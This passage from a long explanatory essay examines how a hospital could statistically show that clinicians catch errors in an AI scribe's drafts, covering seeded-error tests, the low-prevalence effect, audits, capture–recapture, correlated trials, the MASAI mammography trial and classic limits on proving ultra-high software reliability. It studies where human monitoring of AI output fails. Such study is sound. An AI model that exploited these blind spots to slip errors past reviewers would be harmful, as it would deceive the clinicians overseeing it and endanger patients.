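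The same arithmetic weakens a test in which reviewers miss nothing. If the hospital's clinicians recognised a third of the 299 seeds as planted, only about 200 were real trials, and the upper limit on the miss rate rises from 1% to 1.5%.

Reviewers can be kept from recognising planted cases, at least in some settings. Over nine months, Evans and colleagues added their 50 cancers and 50 normal scans, with invented names and matching histories, to the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a planted case.

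### Rare errors are easier to miss

A test that packs 299 errors into a few sessions also makes errors far more common than they are in real work, and people find common things more reliably than rare ones. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Prevalence is the share of cases that contain what people are looking for.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner described the low prevalence effect in 2005. In their experiment, searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later researchers have found the effect in searches for letters, road hazards, weapons in baggage and signs of disease in medical images.

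Evans and colleagues looked for this effect in a working clinic. The inserted cancers raised prevalence there from about 0.3% to about 1%, and the radiologists missed 30% of them. Nine months after the inserts ended, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases in a session of about three hours that they knew was an experiment. They missed 12% of the same cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the session, so those seven were not too faint to see. The two conditions differed in more than prevalence, so the comparison is imperfect. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the gap, since radiologists would presumably try harder for real patients than in a laboratory.

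If clinicians reviewing notes behaved the same way, a test in which half of the drafts were wrong could show a miss rate of 1% when the rate in daily work was 2.5%. They would then miss 25 errors a year instead of the 10 expected from the test. These figures are only an illustration, because the experiments involved searching images, and reading notes may be different.

How often people spot a target depends on how common that type of target is, as well as on how common targets are overall. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in the smartphone game Airport Scanner. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Even if 1% of the hospital's drafts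 are wrong, a particular type of error, such as an omitted allergy, could easily appear in less than 0.15% of them.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. Searchers' ability to tell targets from other things did not change measurably, but they demanded more evidence before reporting a target, a large shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects. The shift was also larger when searchers learned after each case whether they had been right. Laboratory studies may therefore exaggerate the effect for people who rarely get such feedback, which probably includes most reviewers of AI output.

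Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) attributes many of the misses to people responding too quickly, and found these misses easy to reduce. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes the misses mainly to mind wandering. Not looking closely may also be a reasonable choice. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a task in which checking every line of a financial statement takes 27 minutes and missing an error loses 10 hours, so a full check saves time only if more than 4.5% of statements are wrong. An AI reviewer in that task checked more as the stated error rate rose. The experiment did not involve people, but a busy clinician could reason the same way.

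All of these explanations suggest that *m* may rise as *p* falls. A miss rate measured while the scribe was wrong 1% of the time may therefore underestimate the miss rate for a better version that is wrong 0.1% of the time.

### Keeping errors rare, or seeding for good

The hospital can avoid inflating its result by spreading the seeds thinly. If it seeds one draft in 100, the share of drafts in which clinicians meet errors rises only from 1% to about 2%. But the 299 seeds must then be spread over 29,900 drafts, so the test takes as long as waiting for natural errors would. At a *p* of 0.1%, a similar dilution takes three years. Seeding this way saves the 2,240 hours of checking but no calendar time.

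The other possibility is to plant errors often and never stop, so that errors are as common in daily work as in the test. Experiments on remedies for the low-prevalence effect give this some support. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in 2007. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of cases with frequent targets and giving feedback during them, though this also increased false alarms.

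Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattered single test cases through the work instead. Students looked for a letter T among Ls, or for either a T or an O among similar shapes. Each target appeared in 10% of the ordinary trials. In one experiment, 81 students found 68.7% of the targets in ordinary trials when no test cases were added and 74.4% when they were. The benefit did not depend on feedback, so Becker and colleagues think it arose mainly because the students came to expect more targets.

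Not every attempt has succeeded. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared two readers per image with a single reader who also saw many extra images containing a target, which raised prevalence from 4% to 44%. The single readers, who had been told about the extra images, found more targets but also raised more false alarms. Chen and Howe found no convincing gain in the ability to tell targets from other things, and advised against a clinical trial.

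With permanent seeding, the hospital could claim the measured miss rate only while the seeding continued. The safety case would therefore have to list seeding as one of the safeguards, and a manager who stopped it to save clinicians' time would remove the evidence for *m*.

### Weighting the types of error

Even with realistic seeds, the mix of types will seldom match the AI's real errors. The standard correction is to calculate a miss rate for each type and average the rates, giving each type a weight equal to its share of real errors. In this invented example, the hospital seeds mostly wrong doses, although most of the scribe's errors are omissions:

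| Type of error | Seeds | Missed | Miss rate | Share of real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 200 | 2 | 1% | 20% |
| Omission | 50 | 10 | 20% | 60% |
| Statement credited to the wrong person | 50 | 2 | 4% | 20% |

The clinicians missed 14 of 300 seeds, or 4.7%. The weighted rate is 0.2 × 1% + 0.6 × 20% + 0.2 × 4% = 13%, which means 130 unnoticed errors a year instead of 47. Testing more omissions would help, because they account for almost all of the weighted rate and had only 50 seeds.

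The hospital can learn the weights only by auditing real drafts. If it bases them on the errors that clinicians corrected, it will underweight the types that clinicians tend to miss.

Weighting cannot help with an error type that has no seeds, because its miss rate has not been measured and could be anything up to 100%. Suppose the clinicians catch all 299 seeds, and the seeds cover the types that make up 95% of the scribe's errors in the right proportions. The upper limit on *m* is then 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100%, or about 6%. If clinicians always missed an unseeded type that made up slightly more than 1% of errors, *m* would exceed the claimed 1%.

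To show at 95% confidence that unseeded types make up at most 0.5% of errors, the hospital would have to collect 598 real errors and find none of an unseeded type. At a *p* of 1%, that means auditing about 59,800 drafts, twice as many as it would have needed to bound *m* by waiting. It would also need 598 seeded errors with no misses to bring the limit for the seeded types down to 0.5%. Seeding therefore saves work only if the hospital assumes it already knows the ways its AI goes wrong.

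Because the audit studies the scribe and not the clinicians, hospitals that use the same scribe on similar patients could share the work. The samples would still have to be large. Fox and colleagues found about 177 faulty notes in their scribe census, and a type of error absent from all of them could still occur in 1.7% of faulty notes overall.

Planting errors of known types may not make clinicians better at finding other types. When every test case in an experiment by Becker and colleagues contained the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other one. Chen and Howe describe a similar result from the 2007 experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, in which putting a water bottle in 44% of the images did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%.

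## How a clean record can mislead

A record of 299 errors without a miss supports a 1% limit on the miss rate only if the record is complete, the trials are independent and the conditions of the test still hold. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, sets the same requirements for judging a program by its past operation. The record must include every failure, each run must start afresh, and future inputs must follow the same distribution as past ones. Much software can meet these requirements if engineers take care, according to Ladkin, but human reviewers will find it harder.

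### Misses that nobody finds

There is no list of the AI's own errors, as there is for seeded errors. If the AI scribe gets a dose wrong and the clinician signs the note, the error is recorded as a miss only if it is found later, for example through an audit, a pharmacist's query or a complaint.

Let *d* be the share of missed errors that the later check finds. A wrong draft then leads to a recorded miss with probability *m* × *d*, and *n* wrong drafts lead to no recorded miss with probability (1 − *m* × *d*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving as before gives an upper limit on *m* of about

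3/(*n* × *d*).

If the check finds half of the missed errors, a clean record on 299 errors supports an upper limit of 2% on the miss rate, and the hospital needs a clean record on 598 errors to bring the limit back to 1%. If the check finds only one in 20 missed errors, the limit from 299 errors is 20%. If it finds none, every reviewer has a clean record, including one who signs off on everything without reading it.

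Vets have the same problem when they want to show that a herd or a country is free of a disease, because an infected animal can test negative. AusVet's *Important formulae for surveillance* gives the same expression, with the test's sensitivity in place of *d*. According to *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, all the standard methods it lists for this purpose allow for an imperfect test. Safety cases for human review could easily do the same, but they would need a value for *d*.

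The hospital can estimate *d* by putting known errors into signed notes and counting how many its auditors find. This is another miss-rate test, with its own uncertainty. If the auditors find all 50 planted errors, the lower limit on *d* is still only 94%. A larger sample also doesn't remove the bias from using made-up errors, which are probably easier to find than errors a clinician has already read past. Auditors who find 90% of planted errors might find only half of the errors a clinician missed.

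### Auditing the signed notes

The missed errors are all among the drafts that clinicians signed unchanged, about 99,000 a year at the hospital. An audit takes a random sample of these and compares each with the recording. Lawyers who search large collections of documents call this an elusion test. Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, study AI agents that select items for a human assessor. They prove that, without assumptions about the agents, only checking the items the agents did not select can establish how many relevant ones they missed.

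But a modest audit proves little about *m*. Suppose auditors check 1,000 signed notes, which takes about 75 hours at 4.5 minutes each, and find no errors. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of signed notes could still be wrong, or about 300 a year. The scribe makes 1,000 errors a year, so clinicians could be missing up to 30% of them. If the auditors find only half of the errors in the notes they check, clinicians could be missing up to 60%.

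A random audit can also find no missed errors when review is poor. In the earlier example, clinicians miss 9 errors in routine notes and 50 in complicated ones, so *m* is 5.9%. A random sample of 1,000 signed notes would contain 0.6 missed errors on average, and more than half of such samples would contain none. If 10,000 of the year's consultations are complicated, a random sample of 1,000 of those notes would contain about five. If the hospital knows where misses are likely, it should therefore sample complicated notes at a higher rate and weight the results. It still needs a random sample of routine notes in case it is wrong about where the misses are.

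### Two checkers who overlook the same things

Capture–recapture seems to offer a way to count missed errors with less work. Ecologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark and release a first catch of fish, then make a second catch. If a tenth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish.

A hospital can estimate its clinicians' miss rate by adding a second checker. Suppose a second reader checks a year's drafts against the recordings without seeing the clinicians' corrections. The clinicians catch 891 errors, the reader catches 600, and 594 errors are on both lists. The clinicians caught 594 of the 600 errors the reader found, or 99%, so their miss rate appears to be 1%. The method also estimates how many errors neither of them found. Multiplying the 297 errors that only the clinicians found by the 6 that only the reader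 found, then dividing by the 594 that both found, gives 3, for an estimated total of 900 errors.

This calculation assumes the checkers err independently, so the reader is as likely to find an error the clinicians missed as one they caught. Suppose the scribe made another 100 errors where the recording is muffled, and neither the clinicians nor the reader could detect them. The true total is then 1,000 errors, of which the clinicians missed 109, or 10.9%. The two lists would be the same whether there were no such errors or 5,000.

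Chang and Zhang show that if the checkers tend to find the same things, which statisticians call positive dependence, the method's estimate is a lower limit on the number of missed items. In their worked example, three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers submitted to a conference, and human experts accept 120 of the 200. Of those 120, each AI reviewer alone nominated 30, each pair nominated 6 that the third did not, and all three nominated 12. Among the accepted papers that the third reviewer did not nominate, the first two each found 30 that the other missed, and both found 6. The AI reviewers therefore missed at least 30 × 30/6 = 150 acceptable papers, so they found at most 120 of 270, or 44%. They may have found as few as 13%, because the experts never saw the other 800 papers and might have accepted them all.

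A fourth AI reviewer of the same kind would find at most 30 more acceptable papers. An audit in which experts read 192 of the other 800 papers would estimate the number of acceptable papers missed to within 50, with 95% confidence. This estimate would not depend on how the AI reviewers' errors are related. That is accurate enough for the conference, but the hospital has to distinguish 10 missed errors from 100 among 99,000 notes.

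Positive dependence is likely when people check the same notes for the same faults. If they divide the work, with a pharmacist checking doses and a nurse checking allergies, their lists overlap very little and the formula can greatly overestimate the number of misses. In that case, Chang and Zhang recommend using the formula separately within each specialism.

Capture–recapture can refute the hospital's claim but cannot support it, because a safety case needs an upper limit on misses and the method gives only a lower one. Agreement between checkers cannot support the claim either. Chang and Zhang prove that if agents rely on a shared representation of the items, no statistic of their answers can distinguish a correct consensus from a wrong one.

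### Waiting for missed errors to show themselves

Some missed errors come to light later because they do harm. Breast screening programs count these systematically as interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's final scheduled screening.

MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in mammography, used interval cancers as its main outcome. In the AI group, software gave each woman's mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, with the software's scores and marks to help them. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical work, describes trials of breast screening and colonoscopy as the strongest evidence that AI helps with such tasks.

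*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the group sizes as 53,043 and 52,872, so the rates correspond to about 82 and 93 women. The ratio of the rates is 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Even with nearly 106,000 women screened, that interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI-supported reading to 18% more.

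This was enough for the trial to succeed. Its registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), defines success as at most 20% more interval cancers in the AI group. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* that the planners had calculated they needed 100,000 women for at least an 80% chance of showing this. The result appeared in January 2026, nearly five years after the first women joined in April 2021.

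The hospital's claimed rate of joint failure, 1 in 10,000, is about a sixteenth of the interval-cancer rate. To collect as many events as MASAI did, the hospital would have to follow about 1.75 million notes, which would take more than 17 years.

Interval cancers are also only a rough measure of reading errors. Lång and colleagues cite retrospective studies in which about 20–30% of interval cancers already showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. At that rate, a radiologist could clearly have caught between 35 and 53 of the 175 interval cancers in MASAI. The count leaves out, though, any cancer that radiologists missed in one round and found in the next. MASAI compares two whole procedures, which is what matters to patients, but it does not measure the equivalent of *m*, which is how often radiologists miss the cancers that the software gets wrong.

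Errors in clinical notes would be harder to follow up. A penicillin allergy left out of a note harms nobody until someone prescribes penicillin, which may be years later or never. If one missed error in 20 comes to light within the year, a year with 1,000 wrong drafts and no complaints gives an upper limit on the miss rate of 3/(1,000 × 0.05), or 6%, so the hospital could have missed 60 errors without hearing of any.

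### Three hundred reviews by ten people

The formula also assumes that one trial doesn't affect the next. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, gives the example of a program with an internal counter that can hold numbers up to 255. The counter rises with each run, and a run that starts with it at 255 always fails, so the outcome of that run depends on the earlier ones. Engineers can avoid this by resetting the program's memory before every run. A clinician can't be reset between notes, and reading 39 notes may affect how they review the fortieth.

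Another form of dependence comes from having a few people do many reviews each. Suppose ten clinicians review 30 wrong drafts each and miss none. If every clinician has the same miss rate, these are 300 independent trials and the 95% upper limit on that rate is 1%. But people differ. Suppose one clinician in 20 misses 10.5% of errors and the others miss 0.5%, which averages 1%. There is a 60% chance that a test of ten clinicians includes none with the higher miss rate. Ten clinicians from this group will catch all 300 errors about 14% of the time, compared with 5% if they all had a 1% miss rate.

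The usual correction is the design effect, the factor by which such clustering reduces the number of trials. Score each review 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, and call the variance of one score *v*. If one person's *k* scores are independent, their total has variance *k* × *v*. If every two scores by the same person have correlation *r*, each of the *k*(*k* − 1) ordered pairs adds *r* × *v*, and the variance of the total becomes

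*k* × *v* × (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

The expression in the outer brackets is the design effect. In the group with one careless clinician in 20, *r* is about 0.05. With 30 reviews each, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.45, so the 300 reviews are equivalent to 300/2.45, or about 122, independent reviews. The upper limit is then 3/122, or about 2.5%.

The correction is rough, because statisticians derived it for the margin of error of an average, not for a count of zero. If clinicians' personal miss rates follow a beta distribution (a common assumption about how such rates vary) with the same *r*, the exact limit is about 1.6%. The hospital can't tell from the record which figure is closer to the truth, because all ten people have zero misses and the record doesn't show how much their miss rates differ. It has to take *r* from earlier tests in which some people missed errors.

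Adding clinicians helps more than adding reviews by the same ten. By the design effect, 1,000 reviews by ten clinicians count as 168 independent reviews and give a limit of 1.8%, while 300 reviews by 30 clinicians count as 207 and give 1.4%. The number of different errors matters for the same reason. If the tester shows the same 30 seeded errors to all ten clinicians, the 300 reviews cover only 30 errors. If one in 20 of the scribe's errors is almost impossible to spot, there is a 21% chance that the 30 include no such error.

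MASAI had a similar limitation on a larger scale. Lång and colleagues report that 16 radiologists at one hospital did all the reading in an early analysis of about 80,000 women. This matters less for comparing the two groups, because the radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read. But for estimating how well radiologists elsewhere would do with the same software, the relevant sample is 16 people.

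### When more clean trials lower confidence

When an assessor is unsure whether the trials are independent, a longer clean record can reduce the confidence they can justify. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), Salako and Zhao analyse an assessor who thinks the outcomes of successive tests may be positively correlated. As clean tests accumulate, the confidence that the assessor can justify rises to a maximum and then falls towards zero.

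An invented example shows why. Before a test, an assessor at the hospital considers three possibilities:

- The clinicians miss 0.1% of errors, and the trials are independent (80% likely).
- The clinicians miss 2% of errors, and the trials are independent (15% likely).
- The clinicians miss 2% of errors, but the trials all turn out alike, so that 98% of tests are clean however long they are (5% likely).

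The last possibility is an extreme version of a realistic worry, which is that every error in the test may be easy to catch or the auditors may be unable to see the misses. After each clean trial, the assessor raises the probability of the explanations that made a clean trial more likely, including these two.

| Errors reviewed without a miss | Probability that the miss rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
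| 100 | 91% |
| 300 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 86% |
| 3,000 | 45% |
| 5,000 | 10% |

At first, the clean record raises confidence, mainly because it would be unlikely if the clinicians were careless and the test could show misses. But clinicians who miss one error in 1,000 have only a 5% chance of catching 3,000 in a row, whereas a test that cannot show a miss is still 98% likely to come out clean. A clean record that long is therefore evidence for a faulty test over careful clinicians.

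Salako and Zhao's first paper finds that confidence eventually falls even when the assessor's starting beliefs allow for clinicians with miss rates below 0.1%, and as close to zero as one likes. The paper uses conservative Bayesian inference, which gives the lowest confidence consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs, so an assessor with more definite beliefs may remain confident for longer.

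*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), by the same authors, extends the result to assessors who can justify only much weaker beliefs. In one calculation, a program has passed 100,000 tests without a failure. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the upper limit on the failure rate at 99% confidence is 4.7 in 100,000. If the assessor assigns a probability of only 0.35% to positive correlation between the tests, the limit rises to 1 in 10.

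The exception is a system that may have no faults. In the hospital example, if the favourable explanation were that clinicians never miss an error, confidence would level off at about 94% instead of falling. Salako and Zhao consider it reasonable to assume that a simple reactor-protection system may be faultless, but nobody would claim that a human reviewer never misses an error.

A few misses can therefore increase confidence in a low miss rate. If the clinicians miss exactly one of 3,000 errors, the assessor can rule out the possibility that all the trials have the same outcome, and in this example confidence in the 0.1% rate rises from 45% to almost 100%. One miss would not rule out a weaker correlation, and Salako and Zhao find that each further failure greatly increases the testing needed. They advise assessors to look for separate evidence against the pessimistic explanations. The hospital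 could slip some known errors into its auditors' sample to check that the auditors report them, and include seeded errors that are hard enough for some clinicians to miss.

### When conditions change

A test result applies only to the conditions of the test. Ladkin imagines a company that tosses its coins indoors in summer to show that they are fair, and a customer who wants to toss them in a windy beer garden in winter. The company can only describe its test conditions and promise the same results if the customer reproduces those conditions.

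Daniels and Tudor, two critics of statistical testing, give the example of a program that crashes on leap days. It starts on 1 March 2016, runs for 35,040 hours without a failure by 28 February 2020, and crashes the next day. They think the long record would have given high confidence in the program. Ladkin answers that no statistical model justifies confidence about an input that the record does not contain. This is correct, but it doesn't help the program's user, because people don't always know which conditions matter. In Ladkin's earlier paper, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite positioning at all. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

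In a test of human review, the version of the AI is one of the test conditions. Suppose the vendor updates the hospital's scribe during the test, after 250 of the 299 errors. Only 49 trials involve the new version, and they give an upper limit of 5.9%. The hospital can count the other 250 only if it can argue that the new version's errors are as easy to spot as the old one's. An update could make errors harder to spot without changing the error rate, for example by making the drafts more fluent or by no longer putting doses in bold. MASAI has the same weakness. It tested version 1.7.0 of Transpara, and its main result appeared more than three years after the last woman joined.

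The clinicians' patients change too. A test that runs from May to August contains few notes about winter infections, and a new specialist clinic brings new drugs and new kinds of scribe error.

The reviewers may change the most. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that people rely on an AI system more after each satisfactory use, even if the evidence doesn't justify it, and that severe failures may be too rare to correct this overreliance. They call the gap between actual and justified reliance "calibration debt". Their article is a perspective piece, and its graph of the gap is a schematic without data. They cite experiments in which users often accepted incorrect AI recommendations, but a single experiment does not show how reliance grows over months of use.

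A clean record can plausibly make reviewers less careful. A clinician who reviews 20 drafts a day sees a wrong one about every five working days if the AI scribe errs in 1% of drafts, but only about every ten weeks if it errs in 0.1%. Each sound draft in between gives the clinician a reason to read the next one a little faster, apart from any rare-target effect. Fatigue can also change the miss rate between the start and end of a shift, and a test taken only in the morning would not detect that change.

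If the miss rate rises during the test, the zero-failure bound applies to the average rate over the test, not the present rate. Suppose the clinicians miss nothing for nine months, then grow careless and miss 4% of errors in the last three. If the test's 300 errors are spread evenly over the year, 75 fall in the careless period, and the chance of a clean record is 0.96⁷⁵, or about 5%. A clean year is therefore only just enough to rule out a present miss rate of 4%, and the last 75 errors would be enough by themselves. Without an argument that the clinicians have stayed the same, the first nine months don't lower that limit.

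Continued seeding can show a large deterioration quickly, even though demonstrating a small miss rate takes a long time. Suppose the hospital seeds 20 errors a week across all its clinicians, and their miss rate jumps to 5%. They would then have a 98% chance of missing at least one seeded error within four weeks. Once the hospital has dealt with the cause, its clinicians must catch 299 new seeded errors without a miss to support the 1% claim again, which takes 15 weeks. After each update, the hospital would also have to audit the new version's drafts to learn which types of error to seed.

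## The argument that very high reliability cannot be shown by testing

The hospital needs 299 errors without a miss to support a 1% limit on *m*, and each further tenfold reduction in the limit takes about ten times as many errors. The same arithmetic applies to software in aircraft and reactors, but engineers there need to show failure rates millions of times smaller. In 1993, two pairs of researchers argued that nobody can demonstrate rates that low by testing. Their argument makes an exception for systems that testers can run much faster than people use them, and human review seems at first to be one of these.

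### Ten billion hours to the first failure

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered programs that control aircraft and industrial plants. They call a system ultrareliable if it fails less than once in ten million hours. A typical requirement for a flight computer is a failure probability of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) for a 10-hour flight. Such strict requirements are reasonable for large fleets. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 10% chance of at least one failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

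Butler and Finelli begin with the nature of software failure. A program does not wear out, and a fault in it is there from the start. But the inputs arrive unpredictably, so nobody knows when one will trigger the fault, and failures in service look random. They then assume that every input has the same small probability *p* of causing a failure. (Here *p* refers to a program's inputs, not to the scribe's error rate.) If the program receives *K* inputs an hour for *t* hours, the probability of at least one failure is

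1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷᵗ, or very nearly 1 − e⁻ᵖᴷᵗ.

This is an exponential distribution, and its mean time to failure describes it completely. Butler and Finelli also treat the program as a black box, so testers run it under real conditions and observe only whether it fails. Finally, they assume that a test must continue until at least one failure occurs.

A system that just meets the requirement has a mean time to failure of 10 hours divided by 10⁻⁹, or 10¹⁰ hours, which is 1.14 million years. Running several copies at once divides the expected wait for the first failure by the number of copies. The wait would be 114,000 years with ten copies, about as many as Butler and Finelli thought anyone could usually afford, and still 114 years with 10,000.

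Stopping a test at the first failure also gives an untrustworthy result. If such a test rarely rejects a good system, it would pass a system ten times worse than required more than half the time. Waiting for three failures fixes this, but takes 342 years with 10,000 copies of the system.

The test does not have to produce a failure, because an upper bound on the failure rate can be calculated without one. But by the rule of three, the test would then need 3 × 10¹⁰ hours without a failure, which is again 342 years with 10,000 copies running. The international standard IEC 61508 uses the same arithmetic. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reports that, for continuously operating systems at its most demanding level, the standard lists 3 billion failure-free hours at 95% confidence.

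Daniels and Tudor reject the assumption that most software has a constant failure probability. They point out that running a million copies for an hour does not show that any copy will run for two hours. This undermines the use of 10,000 copies, but it does not make the test shorter. Butler and Finelli note that if the probability changes over time, testers have to estimate it at every point in the mission, which takes more testing.

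### Extrapolating from the faults already fixed

When a program fails during testing, testers usually fix the fault and continue, so the program improves. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this improvement to predict the failure rate of the latest version without testing that version from the beginning.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an experiment with six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after testers removed one bug to 0.08% after they removed six. On a logarithmic scale the points lie roughly on a straight line, with each removal cutting the failure rate by a factor of about four. A flight computer that reads ten inputs a second must have a failure probability of at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, and the line reaches this level after 23 removals.

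However, the testers cannot remove the 23rd bug until it causes a failure, which happens about once in 10¹⁴ inputs. At a tenth of a second per input, finding it takes about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, finding the last bug alone takes between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These figures also assume that a line drawn through six points continues for another 17 bugs, which nobody could check.

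Littlewood and Strigini found the same obstacle in test records from a command and control system. The table gives the total running time at several points in the test, and a growth model's estimate of the mean time to the next failure at each point. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives the units as seconds.

| Failures so far | Total running time (s) | Estimated mean time to next failure (s) | Ratio |
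|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew nearly twelvefold, but the time between failures grew less than fourfold, to about 18 minutes.

Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns because the faults that cause frequent failures are found first. Later ones take longer to find, and removing them prevents fewer failures. In a study of large IBM products, about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of running. Zhao calculates in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

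A fix can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how bad that fault might be. For safety-critical programs, Littlewood therefore suggests treating the repaired program as new and counting only the failure-free operation since the last fix.

A hospital that trains its clinicians between tests could make the same mistake. Suppose they miss 8% of seeded errors at first, 4% after one round of training and 2% after another. A curve through these figures falls below 0.1% after five more rounds. But the first rounds probably correct the mistakes that clinicians make most often, and the hospital has no evidence that more training will correct the rarer ones as quickly. It would need a test of 2,995 errors to find out whether the miss rate had fallen below 0.1%.

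### A clean run gives even odds of another

If testers stop fixing the program and let it run, they may see no failures. Littlewood and Strigini worked out what an observer with no other knowledge can conclude from *t*₀ hours of running without failure.

Suppose that the program fails at a constant but unknown rate λ per hour, so that it survives *t* hours with probability e^(−λ*t*). Before the test, the observer treats every value of λ as equally likely. After *t*₀ clean hours, Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence, gives each value a weight in proportion to how probable it made the clean run. That weight is *t*₀e^(−λ*t*₀), where the *t*₀ in front makes the weights add up to 1. Averaging the chance of surviving another *t* hours over all these values gives

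∫ *t*₀ e^(−λ*t*₀) e^(−λ*t*) dλ = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*),

with the integral running from zero to infinity. If *t* equals *t*₀, the answer is one half. A clean run gives even odds of another clean run of the same length, and anyone who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure has to watch a billion hours first.

Much the same is true of reviewers. If an observer starts out thinking every miss rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, then after a reviewer catches *n* errors in a row, the observer's probability that the reviewer will catch the next *k* is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *k* + 1). After the hospital's 299 trials without a miss, that gives its clinicians a 50% chance of catching the next 299 errors and a 23% chance of catching all 1,000 in the coming year.

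Littlewood and Strigini admit that starting from complete ignorance is unrealistic, so they also considered observers with definite beliefs. In their example, the system must have an even chance of running for 10⁶ hours (114 years) without failure, but the testers can run it for only 10³ hours (six weeks). If it doesn't fail in the test, an observer who started from ignorance gives it a 0.1% chance of lasting 10⁶ hours. An observer who ends at 50% must have started close to that, at 45.8% in one of their cases and 49.9% in another. The test adds very little to that observer's confidence, most of which comes from whatever justified the starting belief.

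A good track record cannot demonstrate very high reliability either. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the observer knows nothing else about it, the probability that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, there is still about an 8% chance that the next product falls short. Mathematical proofs of correctness help, but they can contain mistakes, and they apply to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may be wrong. Butler and Finelli also ruled out combining several separately written programs, because testing could not show that these fail independently.

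Littlewood and Strigini describe two responses that regulators have adopted. Civil aviation authorities certify software on evidence of good practice, without a numerical failure rate. The rule that a clinician must review every AI-drafted note is similar, because it requires an activity without specifying its success rate. British nuclear guidelines instead did not let anyone assume a software failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand, so designers had to get any further safety from separate protective systems. A hospital could similarly limit how low a miss rate it assumes for review.

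### The authors' second look

Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, concluded that their basic message still held. Faster and cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. A billion simulated runs is a large enough sample, but the result may still be wrong because of errors in the test equipment or in the oracle, the procedure that decides whether each output is right.

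Requirements had since become stricter. The protection system for a proposed British reactor was supposed to fail at most once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for the Sizewell B reactor 20 years earlier.

Littlewood and Strigini also objected to how others had used their paper. They had proposed no fixed limit on the reliability that can be demonstrated, though many readers credited them with one, often 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. The limit depends on the system, the evidence that testers can collect and the money available, so it has to be worked out for each case. Some engineers had cited the argument in defence of certifying software without numbers, but Littlewood and Strigini wanted the uncertainty stated as a probability. They said that if they rewrote the paper, they would put more emphasis on how confident anyone can be in a claim.

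### Systems that can be tested faster than they are used

Butler and Finelli's own calculations contain an exception. What matters in a test is the number of inputs, and a system that receives few inputs in service does not need many to represent a 10-hour mission. If testing one input takes time *R*, the expected time to the first failure is about

*R* × *K* × *t* / *P*,

where *P* is the permitted failure probability for a mission of *t* hours. The table applies this to the flight requirement, with a tenth of a second for each test.

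| Inputs in service | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 a day | 1.32 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

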